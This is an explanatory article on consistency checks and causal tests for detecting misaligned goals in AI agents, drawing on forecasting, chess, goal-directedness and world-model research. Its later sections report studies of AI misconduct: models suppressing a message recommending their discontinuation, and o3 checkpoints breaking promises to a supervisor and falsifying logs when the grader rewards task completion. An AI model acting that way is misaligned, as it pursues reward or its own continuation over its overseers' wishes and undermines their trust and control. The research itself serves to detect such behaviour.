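# Consistency checks on long-run agent behaviour as a test for misalignment

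## The 2024 proposal and the checks it would extend

A consistency check tests whether several outputs or actions of one AI system fit together under a stated rule. The tester does not need to know the right answer to any single question, because two answers that cannot both be right reveal an error. Most existing checks are short-horizon, meaning they compare single answers, such as the probabilities a system gives to an event and to its opposite. A long-run check would compare whole courses of action, or many decisions spread over time. Long-run checks are of interest for AI safety because a misaligned agent, one that pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend, may take steps that look harmless one at a time.

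The AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety team at Google DeepMind suggested that causal research could help to build long-run checks. The suggestion appears in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), which was posted on 20 August 2024 and summarises the work the team had published since the start of 2023. Its section on "Causal Alignment" presents causality as a general tool for understanding what agents that are "trying" to achieve goals will do. The team had developed algorithms that pick out the parts of a system that it makes sense to treat as agents. According to the summary, these algorithms could in principle also determine what an agent is optimising for.

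According to the section's last sentence, the same research can help to design "consistency checks that look at long-run behavior of agents in environments", as an extension of the "more short-horizon consistency checks we have today". The proposal is limited to this sentence, without a design, an experiment or examples of the short-horizon checks. One candidate is semantic entropy, which appears elsewhere in the summary. This method, from a *Nature* paper led by Farquhar, uses the consistency of a model's outputs to predict false answers.

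### Checks that need no ground truth

The fullest early account of such checks comes from outside DeepMind. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked how people could evaluate a system that is better at its task than any available judge. They start from two conditions, P and Q, that a person can verify. Whenever some inputs satisfy P, the true answers to them must satisfy Q, whatever those answers are. A model f is consistent with the pair of conditions if, for all inputs,

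P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

The check relies on a rule that the true answers must obey, but it can be run without knowing those answers. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup. To be consistent, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the tournament without doing that. If the second forecast is 40%, we know before the tournament that at least one of the two is wrong, though not which one. A single violation proves an error, but a record without violations is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since wrong forecasts can still be consistent with each other.

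Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine already too strong for humans to judge. It scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). The checks follow from the rules of chess. If White and Black swap set-ups and the turn switches too, the player to move faces the same problem, so the score should not change. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change it either.

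The authors mirrored 400,000 positions from a database of games. The engine's score changed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of them, and by more than 0.5 in fewer than 0.01%. Rotations and reflections caused more failures. Across 200,000 positions, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Those positions were synthetic, pawnless boards with many pieces, which are rare in master play, so the 20.2% is a poor guide to how often the engine errs in a real game. The large failures are more informative. In some, a rotation or mirroring changed the engine's estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. An eightfold increase in search cut the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, and a genetic algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

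The forecasting test put 380 questions, with 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The 279 negation and paraphrasing questions came from an existing dataset, Autocast, and the rest were created partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. Each violation received a score from 0 to 1 and counted as strong above 0.2.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
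| The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases of a question get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise (or only fall) do so from year to year | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a test that repeated the same question four times, randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrasing violations.

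Both models and their percentages are long out of date, but one side experiment is still useful. GPT-4 was instructed to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the Bayes' rule results did not improve. Since improvement on one check did not carry over to the others, it is harder to infer a general property of a system from a handful of rules.

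### Betting against a forecaster

Fluri and colleagues scored each rule on its own scale, so bad results on different rules were hard to compare. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) scored every rule in the same unit, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two candidates in an election a 60% chance of winning, and one of them must win. If these probabilities are used as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the named candidate wins, a trader can sell one ticket on each candidate for a total of $1.20, pay out $1 on the winning ticket, and keep 20 cents whoever wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the forecaster had said 40% for each, the trader would buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1.

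The actual measure uses a slightly different market, in which a trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens. For an event with forecast p whose negation has forecast q, the guaranteed profit comes to

V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

V is zero exactly when p and q sum to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a V of about 0.01, which the authors chose as the threshold for failing a check, and the 60/60 election gives about 0.04. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1, but these forecasts give nearly 0.06 because the same gap raises V more when forecasts are close to 0 or 1.

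Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, overall consistency violation scores correlated with forecasting error at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the metric. They concede that some of this correlation arises because stronger models do better at both. A useless forecaster that answers 50% to every question would still pass the negation and paraphrasing checks.

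Recent models still fail checks of this kind. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about fourteen linked events in a stock's next-day return, with each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. When they put all fourteen questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, its incoherence almost vanished. This matters for long-run checks, where the decisions are far apart, because a model can reconcile its answers to related questions when they appear together, and a test that presents them together may miss the incoherence. The evidence covers stock returns only. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, reports excellent scores for most models on two simpler measures, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and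 one for chains of implication. The two results are compatible if models have more difficulty with richer sets of rules, and Andrews and Sarkar did find more incoherence where the events had more logical connections.

Attempts to make models more consistent have had mixed success. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on forecasting reduced arbitrage violations by 15% overall but increased negation violations by 46%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* with a second model that reads the reasoning behind a cluster of related forecasts and revises them jointly. It cut the violations of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 82–90% and its forecasting error by 9.3%, though the method still requires someone to specify how the questions relate. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*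 (2025) applies a similar idea to behaviour by training models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt that would otherwise lead them to flatter users or drop their safeguards.

The checks described so far concern what a system asserts. Paleka and colleagues named decisions as a direction for future work, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains how the mathematics carries over. Suppose a shopper picks basket A when basket B was affordable, and later picks B when A would have cost strictly less than the budget. No stable set of preferences that favours more over less can explain both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a set of purchases contains no such reversal, direct or through a chain of comparisons, some utility function explains all of them. Andrews states plainly that a system can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible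 objectives. A check for misalignment therefore needs a rule that refers to the intended goal, because a competent misaligned agent would also act coherently toward some goal.

### From answers to trajectories

Shah and colleagues give no example of an agent in an environment, but a robot vacuum cleaner is one. An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over one or more steps. The vacuum cleaner's policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps its sensor readings so far to its next movement. The full sequence of states and movements over one afternoon is a trajectory. Suppose the owner wants clean floors, but the manufacturer trained the machine to maximise the dust it collects. On nearly every move, driving towards the dirt serves both goals. The best action for each goal differs only where the machine can make dirt, for instance by knocking over a flowerpot.

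A causal model of the flat describes which variables influence which, precisely enough to predict what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. Knocking over the pot, for example, puts soil on the carpet, which makes the floor dirtier and leaves more dust to collect. An intervention is a change made deliberately to see how the agent responds. Here, the owner moves the pot into the machine's path and watches. The machine has reason to steer around the pot if it pursues clean floors, but not if it pursues dust.

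One obstacle to applying the older checks to each movement in turn is that actions alter later states. Fluri and colleagues put their questions to a model in parallel, and they acknowledge that their framework does not fit predictions that influence their own outcomes. Such influence is normal for an agent. Once the machine has knocked over the pot, every later sensor reading differs as a result.

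Two runs therefore rarely meet the same situation. If they have a 1% chance of diverging at each step, the chance that they are still together after 100 steps is 37%. A tester who wants to compare the next action may wait a long time for two runs to reach the same state. The machine's goal may also not show in its behaviour until late in a run. If the pot is in the last room, an hour of blameless cleaning gives no evidence of which goal the machine pursues, and a check that stops after an hour will pass the machine.

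The rules of chess determine which boards are equivalent, and probability theory determines which forecasts conflict, but nothing comparable determines which changes to a flat should leave a vacuum cleaner's conduct alone. A causal model could supply such a rule. This is probably the most natural reading of the 2024 sentence, although it is a reconstruction and is not stated in the paper. In the notation of Fluri and colleagues, P would relate two environments instead of two questions, and Q would relate the trajectories that the agent produces in them. If two flats differ only in ways that, according to the causal model, do not affect how clean the floors get, the machine should leave the floors equally clean over many runs. If they differ in whether the pot is within reach, the number of toppled pots should not rise beyond what clumsiness explains.

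Software researchers have begun to compare trajectories, though for other purposes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an agent's trace as its sequence of calls to outside tools, each with its arguments, followed by a final reply. It defines consistency as the similarity between traces from repeated runs on the same task, so an agent that pursued the wrong goal in the same way every time would score perfectly. Metamorphic testing, which checks a relation across several runs of a program, comes closer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called NoD-DGMT for agents with bodies. It varies positions, actions, conditions and scenes, and flags a plan if a varied scenario yields a more efficient trajectory than the original. The method compares whole trajectories under a rule, but it looks for inefficiency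 rather than misalignment.

### The causal agenda in 2026

DeepMind's team described its causal research again in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), which gives the recent focus as "exploring the limits of what can be learned about agents" from experiments, including their beliefs, goals and intents. Shah and Farquhar report a proof that generally competent agents must learn world models (predictions of what their actions will bring about) that outsiders can identify from behaviour. They also report work on measuring goal-directedness in language models (how far the pursuit of a given goal explains what a model does). In the same line of research, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's conduct in a new environment, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

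Shah and Farquhar hope to develop these strands into "a more general theory of behavioural interpretability" and practical tools for agentic systems. They do not mention consistency checks there. In a separate section on alignment evaluations, they describe honeypot tests and an auditing framework for detecting sabotage, but do not present either as a consistency check. Literature searches found no published DeepMind method of the kind proposed in 2024. This is weak evidence that the company has none, because Shah and Farquhar say that some of the team's other work is unpublished.

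## Testing which goal an agent pursues by changing its environment

Putting the flowerpot in the vacuum cleaner's way can reveal its goal because the two possible goals then favour different movements. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A general version of the flowerpot test, also a reconstruction, has five steps.

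1. State the assigned goal and at least one rival, precisely enough to rank outcomes.
2. Use a causal model of the environment to find an intervention under which the goals recommend different actions.
3. Write down how likely an agent with each goal would be to take each action.
4. Run the agent, several times if its policy is probabilistic.
5. Compare what it did with the predictions.

A tester cannot tell which goal an agent pursues from environments in which the goals call for the same behaviour, however many the tester runs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result, that if too few training environments distinguish the true goal from a proxy, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still come close to the best possible score. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

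Researchers have to make their predictions before the run. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, explains what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which someone threatens to discontinue a model, and keep adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat and the model misbehaves less, they can't conclude that the threat caused it to misbehave. They had picked a version in which the rate of misbehaviour happened to be high, so almost any change would tend to lower it.

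### A purchasing agent and three price rises

The following example is invented. A company tells an agent to buy parts at the lowest cost, and the agent always orders from supplier A. Since A is the cheapest, its orders fit the instruction. They also fit a preference for A that has nothing to do with cost. To separate the two, the tester raises A's price above its competitor's on three occasions. Suppose an agent that favours A would stay with it 90% of the time, and one that minimises cost would stay 10% of the time, by mistake. The agent stays twice and switches once. If the trials are independent, the probability of this record is

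- 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under favouritism
- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under cost-minimising

so the evidence favours favouritism by 9 to 1. This is not yet the probability that the agent favours A. A tester who began with a 1% suspicion should now hold one of about 8%. The trials may also not be independent. If the agent remembered its first order and simply repeated it, the second stay adds nothing, and the remaining stay and switch cancel out.

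An agent that never opens the new price list will stay with A whatever its goal. If the agent overlooks each price rise half the time, the probability of staying is 0.95 under favouritism and 0.55 under cost-minimising. The same record of two stays and one switch now favours *cost-minimising* by about 3 to 1, because the stays are weak evidence while the switch is still nine times more likely from a cost-minimising agent. A tester can avoid much of this problem by checking the log and excluding trials in which the agent never saw the new price.

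Järviniemi and colleagues faced the same problem with real models. They built 11 workplace scenarios in which a language model could act against people's wishes, for instance by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected 628,653 samples across 23 models. They prefer changes in behaviour to raw rates because one rate can fit several explanations. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may have little drive for self-preservation, or it may leave all human procedures alone. Comparing its behaviour when interference would and would not change the outcome gives more direct evidence about self-preservation.

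One of the 12 features was whether the unsanctioned action would work. A model that acts for the sake of results should misbehave less when misbehaviour is useless. The effect was small, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models. But they do not know whether the models' beliefs changed accordingly, and the change in the environment was often subtle, whereas threats and goal conflicts could fill several paragraphs. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, had more consistent effects. Where these features made a significant difference, they raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases.

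### Changing beliefs instead of prices

A tester can also change what the model believes about its situation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI deception, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether a model seeks to serve its developers or to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. The two goals produce exactly the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

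The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy uses the style that the grader prefers in its own documents more often than the other copy does, the model is following the grader.

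An earlier version of the test, which used documents about only one party, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour therefore didn't show whether it was trying to please the leadership or follow EU law. Putting the two parties in direct conflict removes this ambiguity.

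The 0.9 and 0.1 in the purchasing example were made up. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose goals they knew. They had trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it placed the user-pleasing version slightly on the grader's side, so a tester who did not know that version's goal would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers attribute this to the version's weak training, and note that it still leaned further towards users than the original model did.

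They then applied the test to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards task completion, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before any documents, so most of the difference comes from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, about falsifying logs, produced a similar pattern.

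The result is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty on these tasks depended on what it thought the grader wanted. It does not show whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Document training also did not fully solve the problem of getting models to notice the planted facts, which Højmark and colleagues found that models rarely recalled in some environments.

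### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

The tests so far compare one goal with another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead uses maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) to measure how much of an agent's behaviour a given goal explains. MEG is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

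The tester first writes the candidate goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. Next comes a family of model agents, one for every level of success at U from worst to best. Each is as random as possible given its level of success, so that it builds in no further assumptions. MEG takes the model agent that best predicts the real one, and measures how much better it predicts than uniform guessing:

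MEG(π, U) = maxₘ E[ Σ ( log m(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, m is a model agent, d is the action the real agent takes after observing x, and n is the number of actions available to it. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and runs towards it with probability 0.8. The model agent that best predicts the mouse also runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability for the mouse's choice is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

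Because MEG sums over decisions, weak evidence can accumulate over a long run. Ten separate choices like the mouse's give a score of about 1.9, which corresponds to odds of roughly 7 to 1 for the cheese-seeking model over a random one. For the same reason, raw scores from runs of different lengths are not comparable.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that could make long-run checks shorter. If an agent can influence a later outcome only through an intermediate state, it must score at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the later outcome. In their words, an agent that is goal-directed about next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". A tester could therefore find signs of a distant goal early, but could not tell whether the agent wants the intermediate state for its own sake.

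An agent always scores zero for a goal that it cannot influence. A purchasing agent whose orders have no effect on the weather scores zero for the goal of sunshine, however often the sun shines. A bigger problem for a test of misalignment is that a policy that minimises U can score as high as one that maximises it. For example, a mouse that always flees the cheese also gets 0.69. The paper mentions that making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance would fix this, but keeps the unsigned version for simplicity.

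The purchasing agent shows why MEG still needs interventions. Suppose there are two suppliers and the agent always buys from A. While A is cheaper, the agent scores 0.69 per order both for favouring A and for minimising cost. If the tester looks only at orders placed after A's price rises above the other supplier's, the agent again scores 0.69 for both, because always buying from the more expensive supplier perfectly *maximises* cost. The scores differ only when the tester pools equal numbers of orders from both conditions, with equal price gaps. The agent then still scores 0.69 for favouring A but zero for minimising cost.

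MacDermott and colleagues note that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well in one setting but fail in another. They suggest that interventions might solve this problem, but leave them to future work. Their experiments used only a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the optimal policy's score fell, because more policies could do well without aiming for the goal. A good test therefore needs a goal that is hard to reach by accident.

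The score also depends on which variables the tester chooses. If the tester allows a goal as odd as "do exactly this", any agent that acts predictably looks perfectly directed towards its own actions. A goal-directed agent can look aimless if the tester leaves out an important variable. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and propose studying it as something that emerges in systems of several interacting agents. Their objection is most damaging to a single number meant to capture an agent's real goals. It is less damaging to the purchasing test, which only compares how well two stated goals predict what the agent does next.

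### Unwilling or unable

A mouse with a poor sense of smell will often miss the cheese, however much it wants it. Its MEG score will be low, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it has little interest in cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study led from Google DeepMind, try to correct for this. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

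GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the agent's average performance on the task, R₀ is that of random actions, and R_c is the best that an agent with the same capabilities could achieve. Suppose random choices give a tower 15 cm high, the agent's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16 cm. Its score is 0.5. A clumsy agent that does all it can scores 1 even if its tower is poor.

R_c is the difficult quantity to determine, and Everitt and colleagues estimated it from subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them any number of times, with random errors of about 10%. In a separate subtask, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that subtask to simulate which two blocks it would have picked if it had measured as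 carefully in the main task.

Three more tasks followed the same pattern. The model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height, then actually build the towers despite random disturbances, and finally do it without knowing the block heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using 30 random seeds for each task and subtask and 3, 4 and 5 blocks.

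Most of the models fell short of what their subtask results predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, with shortfalls within the margin of error. The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and then built a suboptimal tower.

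To test whether longer prompts caused the drop, the researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. Performance was generally better than on the full task, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to close the gap. The models ranked similarly across tasks. All eight models are now old, and the study excluded reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, though the method is easier to apply to them.

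The score has two weaknesses as a test for misalignment. First, we can infer from a low score that something kept the agent from doing its best, but not what it was. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Second, an agent that also held back on the subtasks would lower the estimate of its capabilities, which would make its score on the main task look better than it should.

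### Comparing actions with the agent's own map

An agent may also be able and motivated to reach its goal but have mistaken beliefs about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined changes to the environment with an attempt to read those beliefs from inside the model. The agent, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, saw a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

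The first changes resembled the chess checks of Fluri and colleagues. Arghal and colleagues rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, or swapped start and goal, none of which alters the difficulty. They found no statistically significant change in performance.

Other changes introduced a distraction. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which left the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers suspect the model had learned from games that keys matter. A tester who saw only grids with doors could not have distinguished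 this attraction to keys from sensible planning.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover the agent's picture of the grid. Probes are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The best probe identified the contents of a square with about 70% accuracy. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, but was poor at locating walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map, and on average 82.5% of the agent's actions were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from the agent's faulty picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

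There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The real grid accounted for the agent's moves better than the decoded map did, at about 87% averaged over grid sizes. The authors attribute this to forcing the probe to choose one location each for the agent and the goal. Allowing several candidate locations raised the decoded map's agreement above the real grid's, but also made it easier for a move to count as correct. Moves are also more likely to agree by chance on open grids, where two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal. The decoded map could explain 88.4% of mistakes on fairly open grids and 37.4% in mazes.

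The probes were also poor at predicting several moves ahead. From activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning, they predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of runs, although chance would give about 0.1%. A more direct way to test whether the agent uses the map is to alter the activations and see whether it changes course. It did so only when the researchers altered all layers of the network at once, at certain positions in the prompt. Changing single layers at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The activations therefore contain information about the grid, but it is uncertain whether the agent uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

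## What long-run behaviour can and cannot reveal

A tester who uses probes to read an agent's picture of a grid needs access to the inside of the model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the agent's choices can be enough to recover a world model, meaning an account of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A tester can work this out from the agent's policy if the agent accepts many different goals and does reasonably well at each. Shah and Farquhar mention this proof in their 2026 summary.

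### Recovering a world model from choices

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens on 30% of pushes. A tester tells the robot to turn left or right, then push the door ten times, closing it whenever it opens. The robot succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most r times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than r times. The tester sets this task once for each r from 0 to 10, and only needs to note which way the robot turns.

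When r is 2, turning left succeeds with probability 0.38 and turning right with probability 0.62, so a robot that knows the door turns right. When r is 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it turns left. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives the tester an estimate of about 0.3. A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point, but not far from the right one. If it always achieves at least 60% of the best possible success rate, it might turn left when r is 2. It can't do so when r is 1, because turning left would then succeed with probability 0.15 and turning right with probability 0.85.

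In the general version, an action takes the environment from one state to another with probability P. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest one. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Theorem 1 guarantees that the tester can recover an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

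|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5 and a depth of 51, the bound is 0.10 if the agent never falls short and about 0.14 if its failure rate is 0.5. A depth of 51 corresponds to 25 pushes of the door, since each push uses two sub-goals and the first turn uses one. Halving the error takes about four times the depth.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at the same depth is 0.02, twice the probability, even for a flawless agent. An agent can therefore pursue long goals well without having learned how likely a rare accident is.

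Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tried, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

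The result depends on long goals. Theorem 2 shows that when agents behave optimally on goals they must achieve immediately after their first action, their behaviour yields only trivial bounds on the probabilities. To open a door on the next move, for example, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It will push the door whether pushing works 90% of the time and kicking 10%, or pushing works 2% of the time and kicking 1%.

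This is the best theoretical case for long horizons. The method works because the same agent is asked to pursue many different long-horizon goals. The tester may need to see only the first move under each goal, so the result isn't a case for simply watching an agent longer.

### What the theorem assumes

The tester must know which goal the agent is pursuing on each occasion. The environment must have finitely many states, its probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never randomises.

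Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the last two assumptions. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose left or right by coin toss, reach at least half the best success rate every time, and reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, rising from 0.10 to about 0.18 for a probability of 0.5, 25 trials and no failures. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between the door staying shut several times in a row and opening several times in a row.

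The result for agents that see only part of their environment is less useful than it may appear. Because the goals set no deadline, such an agent can do as well as possible after its first choice by moving at random until the required events have happened. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. The goals also refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying environment. The result still requires a finite environment with fixed probabilities, which excludes a workplace where people change their habits in response to the agent.

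The assumption that the agent's goal is known matters most for a test of misalignment. The theorem shows how to recover what an agent has learned about its environment from its policy, given its goal. If the robot ignores its task and always turns left because it prefers closed doors, a tester who assumes it is trying to succeed will conclude that it thinks the door never opens. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the environment. Both methods need two of the three (environment, goal and policy) to find the third.

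A consistency check could still use the theorem, though this is again a reconstruction. The tester would estimate the same probability from two families of goals. If the agent pursues both families competently, each estimate lies within its error bound, so the two can't differ by more than the sum of the bounds. A larger gap proves that the agent fell short on at least one family, but it doesn't show whether the agent was unwilling or unable to do better.

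### Two models that fit the same record

A tester who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI's goal is good outcomes, and it has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent grounded. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a single level that 40% of patients had in the original record.

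Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the record perfectly. Working through the five equally common types of patient in each model gives these rates of good outcomes:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original record, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that uses the first model will choose B for the new patients, and one that uses the second will choose A. The tester can't tell from the record which model the AI has, because 60% of the patients never had the new blood pressure. In the first model, B would help two thirds of those patients if they had it, and A would help none. In the second, A would help all of them and B none. More data of the same kind would not change this, since the example already assumes that the tester knows every probability in the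 record exactly.

This is consistent with the world-model theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities do not determine the causal relation between two variables that change at the same time, and a tester here would need to know that relation for blood pressure and outcome. They also cite Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

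Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the tester can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the tester can rule out all but one. An action can be ruled out if and only if some single alternative is better in every model that fits the record. In the simplest case, where the AI knows nothing about the patient before it chooses, the tester can rule out A in favour of B when

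P_B(z, good) + P_A(z, bad) > 1.

The first term is the share of patients on B who had both the new blood pressure z and a good outcome. The second is the share of patients on A who had both z and a bad outcome. In the example, these are 0.4 and 0.2, so A remains possible. Swapping the treatments gives 0.2 and 0, so B is possible too.

The condition comes from considering the worst case. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had the new blood pressure, that 80% of all patients on B had this pressure and a good outcome, and that 50% of all patients on A had this pressure and a bad outcome. The tester does not know how the other 10% would respond. Even if B failed for all of them and A worked for all of them, B would succeed for 80% of patients and A for only 50%, so the tester can rule out A. When the treatment does not affect blood pressure, as here, this method can work only if the new value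 occurred in more than half of the record.

Bellot and colleagues show that records from several environments tighten the bounds. They also show that if the agent learns that something about a variable has changed, and the tester knows nothing about how it changed, no record lets the tester rule out any action. A tester who can run the agent in the new environment can watch what it does instead of predicting it. The limits matter for environments that nobody can test in advance, which include much of what an agent will meet in deployment.

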